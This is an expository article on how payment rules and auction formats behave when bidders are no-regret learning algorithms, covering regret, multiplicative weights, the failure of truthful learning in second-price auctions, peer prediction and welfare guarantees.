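# Steering self-interested AI agents with payments when they learn by trial and error

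## Incentive compatibility, regret and what it means to learn

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who follow their own interests. A designer, such as a search engine selling advertising space, wants a particular outcome but needs information that only the participants have, usually how much each of them values the thing on offer. The designer therefore sets up a mechanism, which consists of a list of actions open to each participant and a rule that turns everyone's actions into an outcome and a set of payments. Auctions, voting systems and schemes that assign pupils to schools are all mechanisms.

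The classical theory assumes that participants study the rules and work out their best strategy in advance. Many participants today are programs that instead try actions, record the rewards, and gradually shift towards the actions that have brought high rewards so far. Guarantees from the classical theory may fail for these programs, depending on exactly what "learning" means.

### A truthful auction and two kinds of dominance

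Suppose Ana and Ben want the same item. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid. This is a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961.

Ana values the item at 10. Her bid decides whether she wins, but Ben's bid sets the price. If Ben bids 6, any bid above 6 earns her a profit of 4. If he bids 12, she would lose 2 by winning. By bidding exactly 10, she wins whenever winning is profitable and never at a loss, so she doesn't need to predict Ben's bid. Economists call such rules incentive-compatible because each participant does best by reporting its true preferences. If Ben also bids his true value, the item goes to whoever values it more, at a price equal to the other's value.

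An action is strictly dominant if it is better than every alternative whatever the others do, and weakly dominant if it is never worse but sometimes only as good. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is only weakly dominant. Suppose Ana's honest bid is 10 and she considers shading it to 7. The two bids give her different profits only when Ben bids between 7 and 10. This hardly matters to a bidder who thinks through every case in advance, but it matters a great deal to one who learns only from the payoffs she actually receives. If Ben never bids between 7 and 10, nothing in Ana's experience favours the honest bid over the shaded one.

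### Regret

Now let Ana hand the bidding to a program, and let the auction repeat with a fresh item each round. The usual yardstick for such a program is regret: the reward that the best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight, minus the reward actually earned. In symbols, over $T$ rounds,

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t),$$

where $u_t(a)$ is the reward that action $a$ would have brought in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the action that the program took. Suppose the program may bid 4, 7 or 10.

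| Round | Ben's bid | Profit from bidding 4 | Profit from bidding 7 | Profit from bidding 10 | Program's bid | Profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | | 7 | 16 | 18 | | 12 |

The best fixed bid was 10, which would have earned 18 in total. The program earned 12, so its regret is 6, or 1.5 per round. Without round 3, the bids of 7 and 10 would have tied at 16 each, which shows that a weakly dominant bid may earn no more than another bid.

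This definition of regret takes Ben's bids as given and ignores how he might have responded if Ana had bid differently. It also compares the program only with fixed bids, so a program that changes its bid at the right moments can beat all of them and have negative regret. Negative regret makes the program harder to predict. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent with a regret of −K against every action could do almost anything for the next K rounds and still end with no positive regret.

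A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero over time, whatever sequence of rewards it faces. Such a learner must randomize, which rules out the obvious method of always repeating the action with the best record so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof. If the learner doesn't randomize, an adversary can predict its next action and give that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. The learner then earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds.

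### Rules for learning

Multiplicative weights is the standard no-regret algorithm. It plays each action with a probability exponential in that action's total past reward:

$$p_t(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s<t}u_s(a)\Big).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how sharply the algorithm reacts. With $\eta=0.1$ and the totals in the table, the algorithm would choose the bids of 4, 7 and 10 in round 5 with probabilities of about 15, 38 and 46 per cent. The bids of 7 and 10 had both earned 11 after round 2, so at that point they would have been equally likely. Hartline derives an upper bound of $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ on the expected average regret for $k$ actions, rewards between 0 and $h$, and a step size suited to the number of rounds $n$. With three bids and rewards up to 10, the bound is about 0.21 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million.

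The rule requires the reward of every action, including those not taken, but a bidder often sees only the result of its own bid. A variant called EXP3 estimates every action's reward from that result. It divides the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action and records zero for the others. These estimates are correct on average, but the guarantee is looser. In the same example, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.48.

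Many results about exploiting or predicting learners also require the learner to be mean-based, a property defined in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). A mean-based learner almost never picks an action whose total past reward is clearly below the best. With rewards between 0 and 1 over $T$ rounds, this means that whenever one action's total is more than $\gamma T$ below another's, the learner picks the action with the lower total with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Common versions of multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based.

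A mean-based learner drops a strictly dominated action, because that action loses by a fixed margin every round and falls ever further behind. Braverman and colleagues observe that such learners soon stop overbidding where the rules make overbidding strictly dominated. A weakly dominated action, however, may never fall behind. Mean-based learners are also slow to respond to change because they weigh old rewards as heavily as new ones. They keep using an action with a large lead well after it has stopped earning rewards.

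Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more the agent would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, choosing the best replacement separately for each action it used. Suppose a learner plays A in rounds 1 and 2 and B in rounds 3 and 4, earning 1 each time. Action C would have earned 2 in each of the first two rounds and 0 afterwards, while A and B would have earned nothing in the rounds where the learner didn't play them. No fixed action beats the learner's total of 4, so its ordinary regret is zero. But replacing every A with C would have gained 2, so its swap regret is 2. Hartline describes a way to achieve low swap regret by running a separate ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action, which handles the occasions when that action comes up, but learning is slower.

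Q-learning comes from a different tradition, reinforcement learning, and most of the experiments on algorithmic collusion use it. It keeps an estimated long-run value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, where the situation might be last round's prices. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

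Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the weight on future rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. With only one situation, no weight on the future and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, a reward of 7 raises an estimate of 4 to 4.3. Estimates for untried actions don't change, even if they are out of date. As Hartline explains, the method assumes that rewards and the next situation depend only on the current situation and action, with fixed probabilities. That assumption fails when there is another learner on the other side of the market, and Q-learning then has no general guarantee of low regret.

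### Where no-regret play ends up

If every player in a repeated game is a no-regret learner, the observed frequencies of their combinations of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria over time. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over these combinations from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action.

The proof follows almost directly from the definition if we imagine a mediator who picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat what it did then. A player's average regret is exactly what it could gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to the best fixed action. If the players have vanishing swap regret, they also have nothing to gain by switching actions after hearing the recommendation, and the frequencies of play approach the smaller set of correlated equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium, in which players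 choose independently and each responds optimally to the rest, belongs to both sets. Learners cannot in general find a Nash equilibrium quickly, since computing one is intractable in the worst case even for two players.

The frequencies of play approach the set, but play itself need not settle. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players, each responding to the other's last move, cycle through the same six combinations of moves for ever. The overall frequencies of these combinations form a correlated equilibrium.

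Incentive compatibility came with one predicted outcome, but there can be many coarse correlated equilibria, and they can differ in everything the designer cares about. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example from a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Two bidders each value the item at 1. In the standard equilibrium, both bid about 1 and the seller collects about 1. Suppose instead that the two bids always match, and are 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each a quarter of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, each bidder earns about 0.271 per round on average, and switching to any fixed bid would earn it at most 0.27. This is therefore also a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the seller's average revenue is about 0.46.

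The no-regret property alone does not prevent real algorithms from converging to such contrived points. Kolumbus and Nisan note that for every coarse correlated equilibrium, some no-regret algorithms converge to it. Each algorithm follows a schedule agreed beforehand as long as the other does, and switches to an ordinary no-regret rule if the other deviates. A designer who knows only that participants have no regret can therefore guarantee only what holds in the worst coarse correlated equilibrium. A stronger guarantee requires knowledge of the learning rule. For instance, Kolumbus and Nisan show that mean-based learners can converge only to a subset of these equilibria.

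### Evidence from advertising auctions

Most of the field evidence comes from search advertising, where the same advertisers compete in a huge number of auctions. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) examined one week of data from nine advertiser accounts on Microsoft's Bing, all in one industry. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, because software was probably setting those bids. Bing ran a generalised second-price auction, which ranks advertisements by bid and a quality score and charges each advertiser the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Unlike in an ordinary second-price auction, bidding truthfully is not generally optimal.

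Regret depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser, which outsiders cannot see. Nekipelov and colleagues therefore calculated the regret that the actual bids would imply at each possible value, and chose the value that minimised regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. About 30 per cent of listings (an advertisement paired with a keyword) had almost no regret, and regret for the rest was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. Bids averaged about 60 per cent of the inferred value.

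Later papers often cite this study as showing that real bidders are no-regret learners, which is a generous reading. Regret in the larger group was spread evenly up to 40 per cent, so the average listing there earned about a fifth less than one constant bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that these listings were still in a learning phase, which is plausible, but a week of data cannot confirm it. The method also picks the value per click that gives each bidder the lowest regret, so true regret may be higher than measured regret. Braverman and colleagues say more carefully that, for most bidders, there is some value per click at which their behaviour has no regret.

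Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden values because the experimenter assigns them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) applied the same method to their earlier experiment with simulated advertising auctions. Their *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) describes the experiment, in which 120 people played in groups of five, with each group playing 1,500 auctions at one per second. Estimates of the players' values that assumed low regret were at least as accurate as those that assumed equilibrium, but they were biased in ways that depended on the type of player. Participants with very low values, who could rarely win at a profit, grew frustrated and sometimes bid erratically.

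A tougher test is whether the model predicts bids it was not fitted to. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, took two weeks of Bing data on 13 keywords and several thousand bidders, fitted each bidder's value and step size on the first 90 per cent of its record, and forecast the rest. A simple no-regret rule, which nudges the bid in whichever direction would have raised profit, missed by 12 per cent on average, against 27 per cent for a model in which bidders always respond optimally to the latest competition. While conditions were stable, standard machine-learning forecasts from past bids did slightly better than the no-regret rule, and the best had an error of about 10 per cent. But when night-time data were used to forecast higher daytime bids, the no-regret rule had an error of 16.5 per cent, against 19.1 for the best machine-learning forecast.

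This is better evidence than a low regret score, but it does not show that regret is the explanation. Much of the advantage in stable conditions came from a term that prevents abrupt changes in bids, so the model may partly be capturing caution. Assuming that advertisers value being seen as well as clicks cut the median error from 9.3 to 7.8 per cent, which suggests that the usual assumption about what advertisers want is somewhat wrong. The forecasts also do not establish whether bidders are mean-based or have low swap regret, and later results depend on this.

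Low regret seems less common among people who bid without software. The property site Zillow tried auctions for estate agents' advertisements in a number of local markets between 2014 and 2016, and *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) analyses six of the busiest. Many agents had high regret relative to their inferred values. Zillow also recommended a bid to each agent. Measured by regret, 29.2 per cent of agents did better than the recommendation, 20.8 per cent did worse, and half did equally well, some of them by following it. These figures are uncertain because most agents spent their whole budget, and in that case their bids put no upper limit on what an impression might be worth to them. There is clearer evidence that agents came to follow the recommendations, which they took in fewer than half of their bid changes at first and in nearly all of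 them after five months.

Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, report that a large and growing share of advertisers in the wider market also delegate their bidding to automated agents, many of which the auction platform supplies. Major advertising exchanges, including Google Ad Manager, have moved from second-price to first-price auctions, according to *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025), so much of the display market no longer resembles the auction format behind the Bing results.

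More automation does not necessarily reduce regret. Today's agents typically work under a budget or a target return, and scale all their bids up or down to meet it. Yang and colleagues prove that, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard, no efficient procedure can guarantee every such bidder low regret while respecting its limits. This holds even if the platform coordinates all the agents. In their simulations of three bidders under widely used control rules, the bids cycled and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. The theorem concerns the worst case and the simulations are much simpler than a real market, so neither measures the regret of actual advertisers in 2026. But the no-regret assumption is less well supported for bidders with binding budgets or return targets, and many real advertisers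 have one or the other.

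## Why a truthful auction does not teach bidders to be truthful

Kolumbus and Nisan proved that learning agents may not end up bidding honestly in a second-price auction, even in a very simple case and even though an honest bid is never worse than any other bid. In their case, two users want the same item in every one of a long series of auctions. Each user tells a software agent what the item is worth, and the two agents bid against each other. Both agents use multiplicative weights, the values stay the same, and neither agent may bid above the value it was given.

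Suppose two agents value the item at 1 and 0.5. The high-value agent ends up bidding anywhere between 0.5 and 1 with equal probability. The low-value agent's bids spread from 0 to 0.5, with somewhat more weight on the higher ones. The high-value agent wins practically every auction, as it would if both were honest, but it pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5, so the seller loses almost half its revenue.

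### How the low agent stops learning

At the start, both agents bid roughly at random, so the high agent sometimes bids below 0.5. Suppose it bids 0.3. Any bid above 0.3 would have earned the low agent 0.2, and any lower bid would have earned nothing, so the low agent's algorithm shifts weight towards bids between 0.3 and 0.5. The low agent learns only from rounds in which the high agent bids below 0.5.

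Meanwhile, the high agent is learning too. The low agent's honest bid of 0.5 never becomes less likely relative to its other bids, so if bids are in whole cents, the low agent bids 0.5 in at least one round in 51 on average. In those rounds, the high agent loses if it bids below 0.5 and earns a profit of 0.5 if it bids above. The probability that it bids below 0.5 therefore shrinks by a constant factor over each stretch of rounds. These probabilities add up like a geometric series, so for a given step size, the expected number of such bids stays finite however long the auctions continue.

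Once the high agent always bids above 0.5, every bid available to the low agent earns zero, so multiplicative weights stops changing the probabilities of those bids. The honest bid keeps the small lead it gained in the early rounds, but more auctions won't increase it.

Neither agent has any regret at this point. The low agent could not have won at a profit, and the high agent would have paid the same price with any winning bid. The outcome is consistent with Nash equilibrium, because a second-price auction has many equilibria, including ones in which the loser underbids. Honest bidding is only one of the equilibria, and these learners have no particular reason to find it.

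If the low agent's bids were exactly uniform, the average price would be 0.25. The early rounds push the bids up, which accounts for the extra 0.02. Kolumbus and Nisan got similar prices in simulations with other algorithms, including 0.26 for follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to each action's total reward and picks the highest. The same pattern appeared when the agents bid for two advertising slots in a generalised second-price auction. Two bidders with constant values are an extreme case, however. Kolumbus and Nisan expect a smaller loss in real advertising markets, where many advertisers compete and their values vary between auctions, but they doubt it is negligible.

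### What users should tell their agents

Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and her rival values it at 0.5. If both are honest with their agents, the first user loses every auction and earns nothing. But if she tells her agent that the item is worth 1, the agent behaves like the high agent above. It wins every auction, even though her rival values the item more, and pays an average price of about 0.27, so she earns about 0.13 per round. Exaggerating more works even better, because her agent then makes fewer low bids early on and the rival's agent learns less from them.

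The rival can do little about this. To win, he would have to report more than 1 to his own agent, and he would then pay on average at least half the first user's report, which is his entire value. In general, Kolumbus and Nisan find that a user's best reply is to exaggerate as much as possible as long as the other user's report is below a threshold somewhat less than twice the user's own true value. The losing user is indifferent between many reports, and the seller's revenue depends on which one he chooses, so revenue cannot be predicted well.

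A second-price auction is incentive-compatible for whoever places the bids, but here the agents place them. Users choose what to tell their agents, and the agents' long-run play determines what the users earn. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, call this game between users the meta-game, and call it manipulation-free if honest reports by all users form a Nash equilibrium.

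They show that the problem extends well beyond auctions. Even a user with a strictly dominant action can gain from misreporting. An honestly instructed agent learns to play the dominant action, and the other agents adapt to that. A false report may lead the agent to settle on a different action, so that the others adapt to that one instead. The false report therefore acts as a commitment. It benefits the user whenever the user would have gained by moving first and letting the others respond, provided that the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

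In one example, two firms each choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. With honest reports, each firm's agent learns to produce 1/6 and earns 1/36 per round. If the first firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, its agent raises output to 1/4, the rival's agent cuts output to 1/8, and the first firm's true profit rises to 1/32. The second firm has the same incentive. When both choose their best reports, each claims a cost of 2/5 and earns only 1/50. Here the misreporting hurts the firms and helps their customers, whereas in the second-price auction it cost the seller money.

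### First-price auctions reverse the result

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, which changes what the agents learn. The high agent won't keep bidding 0.9 if 0.6 would have won more cheaply, so its bids drift down towards the low agent's. If they fall below 0.5, the low agent learns that it could have won at a profit, and it bids more. The bids settle only when both agents bid about 0.5.

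Kolumbus and Nisan prove a version of this for any two mean-based no-regret agents. If the frequencies of their bids settle, the agent with the higher value wins almost every auction and pays roughly the other's value. The proof shows that the agents can only settle on a coarse correlated equilibrium in which neither uses a bid that is weakly dominated against the bids the other actually makes. In a second-price auction, the lower-value agent's shaded bids meet this condition because they do as well as the honest bid against a rival who always bids above 0.5. In a first-price auction, only bids close to the lower value meet it, which rules out low-revenue equilibria like the one described earlier.

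From the users' point of view, the higher report wins and pays the lower report, as in a second-price auction. Each user therefore does best by being honest with the agent, apart from a loss that vanishes over time. So for a single item, the format that textbooks describe as untruthful is the one in which users can safely tell their agents the truth.

The result depends on the bids settling down, which they may not do. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) examines when mean-based bidders with constant values reach a Nash equilibrium. They do if at least three bidders share the highest value. If two share it, they play an equilibrium in nearly every round, although their bidding probabilities may keep moving. If only one bidder has the highest value, which is the ordinary case, they may not reach an equilibrium. The paper's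 counterexample for this last case uses an algorithm that always repeats the action with the best record, which is not a no-regret learner. It therefore doesn't refute Kolumbus and Nisan's conjecture that multiplicative weights always reaches the second-price outcome, as it did in their simulations.

Two extensions suggest the result is fairly robust. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) adds a reserve price, the minimum the seller will accept. The winning bid then tends to the reserve or the second-highest value, whichever is larger, unless the top bidder gives no weight to what it pays. Bidders with vanishing swap regret also reach the second-price outcome when values are constant, because every correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction produces it. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026)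 reports experiments with random values in which such bidders paid, on average, close to the expected second-highest value.

### Two slots are enough to break it again

The favorable result for first-price auctions does not extend to selling two advertising slots at once. In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, the top slot brings one click per round and the bottom slot brings half a click. Two users each value a click at 1. The higher bidder gets the top slot and the lower bidder the bottom one, and each pays its own bid per click.

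Losing now has some value, because even a bid of 0 secures the bottom slot. If the rival bids a small amount, the best reply is to bid slightly more. Once the rival bids more than half the value of a click, the best reply is to bid 0 and get the bottom slot for free. In simulations with honest reports, the two agents' bids climb together to about 0.5, collapse and climb again. This cycle leaves the users slightly better off than they would be in the Nash equilibrium.

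The two users can do much better by misreporting their values. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one user reports the highest value the system allows and the other reports about 0.54.

| | First user earns | Second user earns | Auctioneer earns | Auctioneer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the auction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Learning agents, honest reports | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 31% |
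| Learning agents, equilibrium misreports | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 11% |

The second user's agent, told that a click is worth only 0.54, stops competing for the top slot when bids reach about 0.27. Against an agent with a very high reported value, it bids 0 nearly all the time, so its user gets the bottom slot free. The first user gets the top slot at an average price of 1/6. The users achieve this without exchanging money or messages, but they have to settle who takes which role. Each would prefer to report the very high value, but if both do, both lose money.

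These figures are less certain than the single-item theorems. Kolumbus and Nisan guessed a formula for the agents' long-run bids from simulations and used it to calculate the equilibrium. The formula matched the simulated payoffs closely, but they have no proof that the agents must follow it.

### Making the agents explore first

The low agent in the second-price auction fails to learn because the high agent shuts it out too early. One remedy is to make every agent bid at random at first. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies mean-based bidders that start with $T_0$ rounds of uniformly random bids. Each bidder also draws a new value every round and keeps a separate record, for each value, of what each bid has earned.

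During the random phase, rival bids land in every gap between an honest bid and a dishonest one, so honesty builds up a clear lead. Afterwards the bidders mostly bid their values. Because those values keep changing, the rival bids still look random, and the lead continues to grow. After the random phase, each bidder is honest in round $t$ with probability at least

$$1-H\gamma_t-4\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau^2T_0}{32\,n^2H^2}\right),$$

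where $n$ is the number of bidders, $H$ is the number of possible bids, $\gamma_t$ is the mean-based parameter, which shrinks over time, and $\tau$ is a lower bound on the probability that the highest rival value takes any particular level.

The formula requires a lot of exploration. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the last term falls to 5 per cent after about 5.6 million random rounds. With three bidders, $\tau$ falls to 0.01, and the same reduction takes about 1.3 billion rounds. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and the bidders in Feng and colleagues' experiments converged much faster.

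A more serious objection is that someone has to make the agents explore. A bidder with a low value who bids at random will often win at a loss. The high-value agent's user has no reason to want exploration either, because she pays less when the rival's agent never learns. A platform that supplies all the agents could impose a phase of random bidding, but advertisers who bring their own software could skip it.

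### Making honesty strictly better

The seller can instead randomize the auction. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) returns to two bidders with constant values and first shows that the problem affects deterministic truthful auctions in general. Whether the runner-up learns to bid honestly depends on its step size, $\eta_R$, relative to the winner's, $\eta_W$. The winner needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\eta_W$ to shut the runner-up out, and each of those rounds changes the logarithms of the runner-up's weights by an amount proportional to $\eta_R$. The final lead of the honest bid therefore depends on the ratio $\eta_R/\eta_W$. If the step sizes are equal, the lead stays modest however many rounds there are. If the runner-up's step size is larger by a factor that grows with the number of rounds, the runner-up learns to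 bid honestly in many auctions, including the second-price auction.

The seller can't count on the runner-up having the faster agent. Users choose their software before anyone knows whose value will be higher, so if both values come from the same distribution, this happens at most half the time. With rational bidders, a second-price auction with the right reserve price earns the Myerson revenue, which is the most a seller can earn per round when it knows how buyers' values are distributed. With learning bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, the auction falls short of that revenue by a fixed amount per round under essentially any reserve price.

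Aggarwal and colleagues solve this with a "staircase" auction, in which honesty is strictly better than every other bid, whatever the rival does. Values and bids lie between 0 and 1. The seller tosses a coin to pick one of the two bidders, then gives that bidder the item with probability equal to its bid. One way to do this is to draw a price at random between 0 and 1 and sell at that price if the bid is at least as high. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ then loses an average of $(v-b)^2/4$ per round compared with honest bidding. The low agent in the earlier example loses 0.0025 per round by bidding 0.4 instead of 0.5, even if the high agent always bids 1. The loss is small, but it recurs every round, and any mean-based learner eventually responds to it.

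However, the auction often sells to the wrong bidder or to nobody. With honest bids of 1 and 0.5, the item goes to the low bidder a quarter of the time and remains unsold another quarter. Average revenue is about 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 a second-price auction would bring in with honest bidders but more than the 0.27 it earned from multiplicative-weights agents.

A seller can do better by using the staircase auction with a small probability $q$ in each round and a second-price auction otherwise. Truthful bidding is still strictly better, but by a smaller margin, so the agents take longer to learn it. With standard step sizes over $T$ rounds, the seller loses revenue of about $\sqrt{T}/q$ while the agents learn and about $qT$ from continuing to randomise. A $q$ of about $T^{-1/4}$ minimises the total loss, which is then about $T^{3/4}$. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no truthful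 auction that stays the same in every round can improve on this rate.

If the seller may change the rules once, it can run the staircase auction for an initial period and then switch permanently to a second-price auction. The agents remain honest after the switch because the honest bid already has a large lead, and no other bid can catch up with it in a second-price auction. This reduces the loss to about $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible rate. The seller has to fix the switch date in advance, because bidders would have a reason to manipulate a date that depended on their bids.

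Leaving out constants, the seller would lose about 32,000 times the highest possible value over a million rounds with one fixed auction, and 1,000 times that value with a switch. But the constants matter, and the guaranteed limit on losses for the second method also grows with the square of the number of bid levels. With 100 levels, that limit isn't useful until roughly 100 million rounds, although actual losses may be much smaller.

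The mixed auction also ensures that users in the meta-game can gain only a vanishing amount by lying to their agents, because each agent learns to bid the value its user reported, regardless of the other reports. The average revenue per round approaches the Myerson revenue if the seller mixes a little of the staircase auction into the auction that is optimal for rational bidders.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a stable ranking of bidders. When values vary from round to round, the ranking changes often enough that the runner-up gets the information it needs without the seller's help. Their results cover only mean-based learners. They note that experiments with Q-learning show the reverse pattern, with collusion in first-price auctions and honest bidding in second-price ones.

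### Paying for reports that nobody can check

A similar failure occurs when a designer pays for information instead of selling an item. Suppose Alice and Bob label a long series of images, and the designer can't check the labels. The designer can instead use peer prediction, a family of payment rules that reward each person according to how their reports compare with other people's. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) examines what happens when the people or programs being paid are learners.

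The paper focuses on a rule called Correlated Agreement. Alice receives 1 if her label matches Bob's label for the same image, and loses 1 if it matches Bob's label for the previous image. Suppose that for each image, each privately sees a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and they see the same thing 80 per cent of the time. If both report honestly, their labels match 80 per cent of the time on the same image and 50 per cent of the time across different images, so each earns 0.3 per image on average. Someone who always answers 1 earns nothing on average.

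But suppose that Bob always answers 1. Alice's label then matches both of Bob's labels or neither, so she earns zero whatever she does. If she also always answers 1, neither of them has any regret, and the designer learns nothing about the images. Like the low bidder in the second-price auction, Alice gains nothing from honesty over any other strategy, given what the other agent is doing.

Redesigning the payment rule wouldn't solve this. Feng, Yu and Chen prove that for every rule based on a limited number of recent reports, some no-regret algorithms never settle on honest reporting. Like the contrived bidding algorithms described earlier, these follow a schedule chosen in advance, here a sequence of uninformative answers.

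A narrower assumption about how the agents learn excludes such schedules. Suppose each agent chooses among four strategies: telling the truth, reporting the opposite of what it saw, always answering 1 and always answering 0. Suppose also that it chooses by a fixed rule that depends only on the total each strategy would have earned so far, favours strategies with higher totals, and almost always picks a strategy that is far ahead. Multiplicative weights with a constant step size is one such rule. Under Correlated Agreement, two such agents end up, with probability 1, either both telling the truth or both reporting the opposite of what they saw.

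The proof relies on the constant answers never building up a lead. The total for always answering 1 goes up when Bob's label changes from 0 to 1 and down when it changes back, so it stays between −1 and 1. The totals for truth and reversal always sum to zero, and one of them is always at least as high as every other strategy's total. Each agent therefore keeps choosing an informative strategy at least a quarter of the time, which gives the other agent something to learn from. If Alice tells the truth while Bob reverses it, both lose money on average and their strategies' leads shrink, but if they do the same thing, both gain and the leads grow. In the second-price auction, by contrast, the winner's success left the loser without information to learn from.

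The designer still needs one extra fact, such as which answer is more common, to tell honest reports from reversed ones. The theorem's proof also needs the chance of straying from the leading strategy to fall fast enough as that strategy's lead grows, a condition missing from the version published in 2022. The revised paper adds it, and multiplicative weights satisfies it. The simulations provide little independent support, because the simulated signals broke one of the theorem's assumptions and the measure of convergence also counted pairs who agreed on an uninformative answer. The result covers only questions with two possible answers, and Feng, Yu and Chen leave open whether any payment rule can do the same when there are more.

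## What auctions still guarantee when bidders have no regret

A seller who doesn't know which learning rules the bidders use can still rely on any guarantee that holds in every coarse correlated equilibrium. In a first-price auction with fixed rules, the guarantee for welfare is good, but the one for revenue is much weaker. For a single item, welfare is the item's value to whoever wins it.

### The smoothness argument

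The welfare guarantee comes from a method called smoothness. Tim Roughgarden developed it for games in general, and *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) adapted it to auctions. The proof uses one alternative bid for each bidder and the fact that the bidder doesn't regret passing it up, so it doesn't require working out how the bidders will behave.

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives the simplest version, in which the alternative is to bid half of one's value. Suppose Ana values the item at 10, more than anyone else does, and the winning bid in some round is $p$. If a bid of 5 would have won, she would have earned 5. If it would have lost, she would have earned 0, and $5-p$ is zero or negative because someone else bid at least 5. Either way, bidding 5 would have earned her at least $5-p$.

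If Ana has no regret, her average profit is therefore at least 5 minus the average winning bid. The other bidders' average profits are at least zero, because a bidder who lost money overall would regret not bidding 0. The bidders' combined average profit is then at least 5 minus the average winning bid. Welfare equals the bidders' profit plus the seller's revenue, which is the winning bid. When we add the two, the average winning bid cancels out, so average welfare is at least 5.

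In symbols, let $v_1$ be the highest value, $\bar u_i$ bidder $i$'s average profit, $r_i$ its average regret, and $\bar p$ the average winning bid. Then

$$\sum_i \bar u_i\ \ge\ \tfrac12 v_1-\bar p-\sum_i r_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{welfare}=\sum_i\bar u_i+\bar p\ \ge\ \tfrac12 v_1-\sum_i r_i .$$

The welfare bound holds after any number of rounds, even if the bids cycle forever and never converge. If Ana and one rival each have an average regret of 0.2, welfare is at least 4.6. The argument also works when bidders' values change from round to round, as long as each bidder has low regret for each of its possible values separately.

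A better choice of alternative bid raises the guarantee from 50 to 63 per cent. Syrgkanis and Tardos have the highest-value bidder, with value $v$, draw a random bid $x$ between 0 and $(1-1/e)v$ with density $1/(v-x)$. Higher bids bring less profit when they win, but this density makes them more likely in exact proportion. If the highest rival bid is $p$, the expected profit is at least

$$\int_p^{(1-1/e)v}(v-x)\cdot\frac{1}{v-x}\,dx=\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v-p .$$

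A learner with no regret against any fixed bid also has no regret against a random mixture of fixed bids. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and welfare is at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the highest value.

Syrgkanis and Tardos call a mechanism $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if bidders have alternative strategies whose combined profit is always at least $\lambda$ times the best possible welfare minus $\mu$ times revenue. Welfare is then at least $\lambda/\max(1,\mu)$ of the best possible. The first-price auction is $(1-1/e,1)$-smooth. The all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, is $(1/2,1)$-smooth, so it guarantees half of the best possible welfare.

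Smoothness also carries over from one auction to many. If several sellers run first-price auctions at the same time, the 63 per cent guarantee still holds for the whole market, provided that no items are complements, such as a left and a right shoe. If the auctions run one after another and each bidder wants only one item, the guarantee falls to about 32 per cent. The proof then needs more than low ordinary regret, because in the alternative strategy a bidder behaves as usual until the right moment and then deviates.

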